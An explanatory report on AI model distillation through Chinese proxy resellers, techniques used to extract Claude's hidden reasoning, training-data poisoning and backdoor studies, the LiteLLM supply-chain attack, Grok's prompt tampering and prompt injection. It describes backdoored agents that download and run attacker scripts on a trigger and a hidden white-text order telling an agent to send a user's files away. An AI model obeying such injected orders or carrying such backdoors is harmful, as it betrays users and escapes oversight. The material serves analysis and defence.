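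| Cloud platform | The platform checks the key, charges the account and passes the request on | Whatever the platform agrees to share | The registration details, payment card and network address, unless the platform shares them |
| Model | Claude produces an answer | The question and answer, if its contract with the platform allows | Who will read the answer, and who keeps a copy |

If the proxy had picked an account registered directly with Anthropic, the company would have seen the account's name, phone number and card, and the network address of the proxy's server, all of which could have looked normal. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suspects that customers in China account for some of it. Singapore also has many genuine technology companies, so blocking it would be a poor remedy.

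The text of the request is the hardest part to disguise. A proxy can remove the programmer's name and address without affecting the answer, but it can't remove her code, so any comments that are in Chinese or mention an internal project also reach the model. Such details are rarely enough to identify her, and many customers outside China also write in Chinese.

The aggregators that Chinese AI companies use remove user details automatically. SecureWorld reports that the agencies list automated metadata removal as one of four methods missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Another is central software that sends requests to many models and providers and lets one operator control them all.

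If Anthropic closes the account while the programmer is working, the proxy can resend her request through another one, and she may notice only a short delay. The agencies list this automatic switching between pathways as an advanced tactic of distillation campaigns. Switching alone doesn't prove bad intent, because ordinary commercial routers also switch accounts to cope with faults and usage limits. A stronger sign is a blocked stream of requests that resumes on another platform minutes later, but neither platform can see that pattern on its own.

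Anthropic calls the largest of these networks "hydra clusters". They spread traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single ban shuts them down. Anthropic gives the example of a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic says that network's operators mixed a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. Qian's account of the market suggests a simpler explanation, that a proxy sells to anyone who pays, so a laboratory's requests end up beside a student's without any planning. Both explanations could be true. Most of the other customers were probably also breaking Anthropic's terms, even if they weren't copying the model. Finding the network wouldn't show which customer was the laboratory.

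### What buyers pay, and what they get

Transfer stations usually charge about one yuan, or 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens. Qian puts the typical discount at 70 to 90 percent. Free credits, split subscriptions and accounts bought with stolen cards all contribute to the discount, though Qian could not establish how much of it comes from stolen cards. Customers can also save less than the token price suggests, because a proxy that rotates accounts often loses the stored context that the model would otherwise reuse at a steep discount, and the customer pays for the same text again.

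Some sellers may also deliver a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and asked each model questions designed to identify it. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model. The researchers also tested the method on six services whose models they knew, and found a false alarm rate of 3 percent. At that rate, testing 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm.

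Only some of the 11 failures suggest that someone cheated the buyer. Six matched weaker or cheaper models. Two resellers' GPT-5, for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But four matched a larger or newer model than the buyer had paid for, which looks more like careless routing or an error in the test. The last matched another version of the right model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent correctly through the official API but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. Qian cites this drop as evidence of model swapping. But all three resellers' versions passed the identity test, so something else may have lowered the scores. The three scores are so close that the resellers may share a supplier or a setting, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

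Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the market's size. Zhang and colleagues examined code from two leading AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Twenty-one of them, or 23 percent, used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then traced the resellers' addresses to other projects and found 17 resellers in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed before the researchers finished writing. The sample covers only researchers who published their code, so it can't show how common resellers are among programmers generally.

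Most of the researchers who wrote those papers worked at institutions in China and other places where access is restricted. Qian's list of customers includes professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists, as well as companies that use a proxy for internal work and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. They want a better model than they can get locally, or the same model for less. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that start-ups also use transfer stations because they are more stable than personal accounts, which sellers offer on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram.

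These customers take a risk because the proxy can read and change everything that passes through it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers, of which 18 misused credentials that passed through them and nine inserted malicious commands. A coding agent may run such a command on the customer's computer. The survey detected neither behavior in most of the routers, but customers have no easy way to know which kind they are using.

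The proxy can also keep a copy of every question and answer. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit by selling these records, which could help train another model. Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically or find out who buys the records. If operators do sell them, a programmer using the proxy to fix a bug may unknowingly be helping someone copy Claude.

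## Copying a model through its answers

A proxy's log of questions and answers is good material for training another model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights until it answers more like the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone who distils another company's model never gets that model's weights.

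### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs, and a rival's model is already good at it. The company first needs prompts, in this case thousands of different bugs with the code around them, which it can take from public collections or its own customers. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its customers' coding sessions and replayed them to Claude. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and had another American developer's model solve them.

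The company then sends the prompts and stores the answers. Some answers will be wrong, so it filters them. For bug fixes, it can run each program's tests and keep only the answers that pass. For essays, it may need another model to judge them. It will probably also remove duplicates, refusals and sentences that identify the teacher by name. It then trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

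A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let cₜ be the prompt plus the first t − 1 tokens of a stored answer, yₜ the token the teacher wrote next, and q the student's probabilities. Training reduces this loss:

L(text) = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the tokens the teacher chose. If the company could also see the teacher's full probabilities, p, it could use a richer loss that sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

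L(full) = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log q(v | cₜ)

Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "patch" 70 percent of the time, "fix" 20 percent and something else 10 percent. A stored answer contains only one of these words, perhaps "patch", and the first loss pushes the student towards writing "patch" every time. The second loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are also 70, 20 and 10 percent. With enough sampled answers the first loss averages out to the second, but the company would need roughly 2,100 samples of the word at that point in the sentence to estimate the 70 percent to within about one percentage point.

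Commercial APIs usually return the text and sometimes the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but not the probabilities of all possible tokens, according to the software vendor MindStudio. MindStudio reserves the term "real distillation" for learning from the full set of probabilities, while most developers and governments also use "distillation" for learning from text. Learning from text is less efficient, but any customer can do it, and it works even if the two models divide text into different tokens.

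### When APIs gave away more

Some APIs used to reveal enough for outsiders to calculate part of a model directly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. That layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a table of weights, W, to produce a score for every token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for more than d prompts can work out d, the model's width. They can then calculate W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

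The API returned only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used large bonuses to make a few chosen tokens appear at a time, corrected for the bonus, and repeated this across the vocabulary. They extracted the layer from OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

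OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped the bonuses from affecting the probabilities that customers saw, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack. The researchers recovered only one layer, which can't answer questions by itself, so they did not obtain a working copy of any model. The campaigns that companies have disclosed since then collect the text of models' answers.

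### Grades and reasoning traces

A copyist can also use the target model to grade the student model's answers. The student writes several answers to the same question, the target scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If Claude is the target and gives four answers 3, 5, 8 and 8 points, the average is 6. A common method raises the probability of the two answers above the average and lowers that of the two below it. Because the student learns from its own writing, the training data need not contain Claude's wording.

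In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Zhipu later used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the hacking solutions it had collected from the other American model.

Copyists also value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. A three-line bug fix may have pages of working behind it, including ideas the model tried and dropped. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained students on traces from Claude Opus 4.8. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. OpenAI also found that students did better with exact traces than with summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). But the 71.8 percent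 score suggests that summaries can still produce a useful student.

Providers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so copyists try to get the model to write it out in full. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. This produces a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from the original reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between tags in the answer. Another group asked for a "translation" of earlier reasoning into other languages. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

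Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic shows users only in summary. Along with an answer, Claude's API returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the service look up the full reasoning when the conversation continues. The two companies saved the signatures, started new sessions and got Claude to turn each signature back into the full reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted this kind of manipulation. OpenAI's API now drops the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong.

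### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic has published by far the most figures. MiniMax accounted for most of the 16 million exchanges in the February 2026 campaigns. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). The September report covered seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five.

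| Accused company | Disclosed | Period counted | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July | Over 23 million |
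| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would have required an average of about 2.2 million a day after 5 June, so either the campaign more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later found requests it had missed. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which is more than the average account in the February campaigns sent in total.

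The exchanges served different purposes, which makes the figures hard to compare. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers to customers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code.

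SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which supports what Chinese developers told Qian about proxies selling their logs. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct collection. Anthropic sees an ordinary user's request but not the sale of the record.

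In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts with an instruction that its "thinking content" must be in the user's language. Google concluded from the range of questions that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and says it recognised the attempt in real time. It did not say who was responsible. It also wrote that such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world. The focus on China in other disclosures may therefore partly reflect which cases companies and governments choose to publicise.

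On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). On 12 October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

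### What the attributions rest on

In the February campaigns, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, which is stronger evidence than a shared network address. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That fits a company collecting training data, but a reseller's ordinary customers would probably switch quickly too.

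The September report describes the companies' systems in surprising detail, including how DeepSeek's software chose which customers' requests to forward. Anthropic doesn't fully explain how it knows this, but some of it probably came from the companies' own requests to Claude. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training runs. Anthropic can see the software a company asks Claude to work on, so these requests would be good evidence of how the companies' systems work.

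Some of the other inferences are weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owns a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and takes the limited selection as a sign that MiniMax set up the service to harvest conversations. But a Chinese reseller might specialise in American models simply because its customers can easily get Chinese ones elsewhere. Anthropic does not name the service, so nobody else can check who owns it. Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have extended a free trial to gather material for distillation, but companies extend free trials for many reasons.

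The September report includes a few example prompts, but again no account lists or request logs. SCSP, a Washington think tank that takes the threat seriously, calls the exchange counts allegations by the provider in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) and warns that nobody has independently verified them.

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September doesn't fill this gap. The agencies accuse six named Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They list the American models that several of the companies used and the skills those companies wanted to copy. But they don't publish the records behind these lists, and some of the entries are hard to believe.

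According to the agencies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates would still be wrong. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and use. They also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but the only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's September report is a failed attempt by Zhipu.

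These problems are a reason to put little weight on the advisory's claims about which model was trained on which other model's answers. They don't undermine the main accusation, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each reported distillation separately.

### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes is different from directing them. Other coverage goes further. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies believe Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) uses its headline to attribute the campaigns to China itself, although the White House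 memo it covers was about "foreign entities", mainly in China.

Awareness alone means little, because any Chinese official who read the news after Anthropic's announcement in February knew about the accusations. It would mean more if officials had known in 2024 or had helped the companies get accounts, but the agencies have not published evidence of either.

One of Anthropic's findings counts against close government control. Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage to Claude from a user whom Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. Officials directing these campaigns would hardly have wanted such material to reach an American company. Parts of the government may still have known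 about and approved of the distillation, but the military and police users probably didn't know where their data was going.

### Whether distillation was the core

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement", which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. A direct test would compare versions of a model trained with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

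The volume of data is consistent with copying having contributed either little or a lot to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 percent of the total. But models learn to reason and use tools largely in later stages of training, which need far fewer examples. The last round of fine-tuning for R1 used about 800,000. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be almost a fifth of that number, though they were probably for a later model.

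The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report did say that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. Including the purchase price of the data would not have raised the figure much. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Claude Sonnet 4 output, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The main saving is on the research that went into the American models, which is much harder to estimate.

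Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position. It argues that a developer without its own training process for a skill can improve hugely with a little data from the best model, but that the benefit varies a lot between skills. The newsletter describes most distillation as fairly benign, with a model cleaning and refining data the developer already has. Zhipu's use of Claude partly fits that description, but Claude had also generated much of the data it cleaned.

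Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came ahead of both GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that the model challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. A model that only imitates another should rarely beat it. But The Decoder (2026) reports that K3 did much worse than the leading models in mathematics and in a British test of hacking skills, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. They could also mean that Moonshot concentrated on coding, or that K3 did better on popular tests than on unfamiliar ones.

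SCSP compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If distillation caused the gap to narrow, one might expect it to keep narrowing through 2025, when the agencies say several companies were running campaigns. But the agencies may have missed earlier campaigns, and American models were improving too. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine advances, and that these can't be separated from the effects of copying using the scores alone.

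Axios quotes Michael Kratsios of the White House as saying that companies which build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. This argument is in some tension with the agencies' claim. Distilled models could be unreliable and still take customers from American companies by being cheap. But the weaker they are, the less distillation can explain how close the best Chinese models have come to American ones.

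Distillation probably helped these companies, especially with coding and tool-using agents, where they concentrated their requests. They went to considerable trouble and expense to keep collecting the data, and Anthropic's experiments show that training on such traces improves a student model. This evidence doesn't show that the companies would have fallen far behind without distillation.

### The replies

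None of the six companies named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

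That is true, and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate. Google sells tools for it. The agencies object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions, and the use of the results to build competing models. Their advisory contains no objection to a Chinese company distilling a model with the owner's permission.

American developers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in February that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. A memo from Fudan University (2026) points out this link to export policy. These interests are a good reason to want independent confirmation, though a company whose model really was being copied would have the same interest in saying so.

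The ministry's charge of a double standard is stronger when applied to training data. Authors, artists and news organisations have sued American developers for training on their work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over roughly 500,000 books that it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). The judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. The complaint against the Chinese developers is similar because it also depends largely on how they got the material. Anthropic's record leaves it open to a charge of hypocrisy, but has no bearing on whether Alibaba used thousands of false accounts.

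## Tampering with a model, its data and its instructions

Distillation leaves the original model unchanged, but other attacks aim to change how a model behaves. Attackers can try this when developers collect training data or install the software that trains or runs the model, when someone edits its instructions, and whenever it reads a web page.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can post. People who poison this text often want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase.

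Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model could mean millions of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times,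 for a total of 72 models.

They then had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and scored how unpredictable the output was. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

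In fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse (2 percent) made the attack work more than 90 percent of the time. But developers usually gather this data privately, so an attacker would probably need help from an insider or a contractor.

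The 250-document result doesn't show that anyone can plant a harmful backdoor in a deployed frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited damage, frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about backdoors that steal data. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting documents into the training set, not writing enough of them.

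Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied that difficulty for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. About 3.4 percent of the web pages they sampled had comments. Some 72 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the pages carrying them then passed a typical set of quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt to plant a comment on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments, but only about 6,300 if they first picked out the pages with comments.

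A spam program could manage either number, but 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. The comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the earlier experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, so real spam filters might have blocked many of them. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

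Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, this raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning cut the effect to under 3 points, and generally removed more of it from larger models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer, with a backdoor that made them download a script from the attacker's website and run it. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent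 for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning may have removed less here because the clean examples put little pressure on the models to unlearn what they associated with the trigger.

The 93 percent figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared even once. The poison also made up 0.1 percent of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and they didn't test the much more effective file-path trigger at the lower dose. This evidence suggests that a harmful backdoor needs far more than 250 documents to work reliably, at least in small models.

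### Why a backdoor stays hidden

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, so a backdoor isn't visible in the file. Testers can run the model, but ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for a clean one. Trying phrases that resemble the trigger may not help either, since Souly and colleagues found that such phrases seldom set off their backdoors.

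A tester has no realistic chance of finding an arbitrary trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and a tester who tried a million a second would need more than 30 years to try them all.

Defenders have a better chance of finding the poison in the training data. They can search for repeated text, strange strings, or comments that appear on many sites at once. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. But the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a set of ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on software changes, that stated the rule linking trigger and command. A filter for odd text would probably miss them.

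If one developer finds a trigger, knowing it can help other developers for years. The attacker can delete the original page, but copies remain in old training sets, and every model trained on them is still affected. Developers collect much of the same public text, so others can search their archives for the trigger and try it on their models. The developer who finds it should share it privately at first, because anyone who learns a working trigger can use it.

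A backdoor also becomes visible when it acts. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agent always fetched its script from the same web address. An attacker could rewrite the script at any time but couldn't change the address without poisoning another model. Blocking the address would therefore disable the backdoor for as long as anyone used the model, whereas phishers can move to a new domain within days. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, which can work even if nobody knows the trigger.

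### Malicious files and packages

AI developers also depend on files that other people made. Almost anyone can upload a model to public hubs such as Hugging Face. The weights may contain a backdoor, or the file may contain ordinary malware. Some older formats, notably Python's pickle, can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of them, which keeps out malware but not backdoors. The obvious indicators are the file's hash and the uploader's account name. Both are easy to share, but also easy for an attacker to change.

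Software packages are riskier in one respect, because people install them to run their code. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models, so the machines it runs on often hold valuable API keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

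The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC, and the second, 1.82.8, followed 13 minutes later. The first ran its malware only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, but installing the second was enough to run it (Willison, 2026). The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own.

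A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware, which kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro. Integrity360 reports that this happened at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers discovered the malware at 11:48. Callum McMahon used Claude to confirm what he had found and reported it to PyPI. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38.

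LiteLLM, however, says the packages were available for only about 40 minutes. If so, they were gone about half an hour before Integrity360 says anyone discovered the malware, so at least one timeline is wrong. LiteLLM sensibly tells everyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for infection.

The company published several indicators, which will stay useful for different lengths of time.

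| Indicator | Where to look for it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Installation records, build logs | Years, because old copies of a system may still contain them |
| A file called litellm_init.pth | The folder where Python keeps packages | Years for finding machines infected in March, but the next attacker can rename the file |
| Two domains that the malware contacted | Network logs | Perhaps weeks for blocking, and as long as the logs exist for finding past infections |
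| Hashes of clean releases | Any copy of LiteLLM | As long as anyone uses those releases |

The Python community's advisory database added an entry at 16:15 the same day, less than six hours after the first upload. Openwall (2026) circulated the entry with a link to a machine-readable copy that scanning software can check automatically. But deleting the package doesn't recover what it stole, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine.

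An incident summary on the OECD's page *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't give the number that lost keys, so the figures are at best a rough guide to exposure.

The same attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March and went on to compromise the telecoms package Telnyx on 27 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A company that watched only for the two LiteLLM versions would have missed the Telnyx attack. A warning about the method would have helped more, because companies that had used Trivy could have replaced their publishing passwords before the attackers used them. In a separate wave in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 other packages,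 including the French developer Mistral's Python software.

### What a signature proves

Developers can sign the software and models they release. The developer computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters a single byte, or signs with another key, the check fails. Checking a signature on model weights would show whether anyone had swapped the file on a hub or changed it on a server after the developer signed it.

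After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. The March attackers had uploaded their files directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release system, so checking for a signature from that system might have caught them. But on 21 October 2026, according to LiteLLM (2026), the company's own release system built and published another malicious version with a genuine signature. The company replaced its signing key two days later, and in November it switched to a method that doesn't store a permanent key. Attackers can no longer steal such a key, but if they took over the release system again, they could probably still get a valid signature.

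A signature also can't show that a model was poisoned before it was signed. A provenance record can help. It lists what went into a model, such as the datasets and their hashes, the training code, and who ran it. The record won't show that a document is poisoned, but if another company reports a poisoned web page two years later, the developer can look up which of its models trained on that page. Without the record, it might have to suspect all of them. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security.

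### Changed instructions

People with the right access can change a model's behaviour by editing its system instructions, without touching its weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

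xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

The statement doesn't name the person responsible or explain how they avoided the review, so outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company had given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the safeguards were weak, whoever was responsible.

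Tampering with a model's instructions is much easier to detect and undo than a backdoor, because instructions are short and readable. A company can keep a hash of the approved version, compare it with the one in use every few minutes, and restore the old text if they differ. The hash is useful only until the next approved edit, which might be a day later, and it doesn't help other companies. They would learn more from an explanation of how someone got past the review. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for strange instructions, but this helps only if the chatbot uses the published version. In Grok's case, users noticed the change quickly because the answers were so odd. A small bias in answers about one company or politician could go unnoticed for much longer.

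### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Outsiders can't normally edit a model's system instructions, but they can put text where the model will read it. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it opens as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. Prompt injections exploit this weakness. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a page that contains an order, in white text on a white background, to send the user's files to a stranger. The user can't see the order, but the agent reads it and may follow it. Developers mark outside text as untrusted and train models to ignore such orders, but neither measure is completely reliable.

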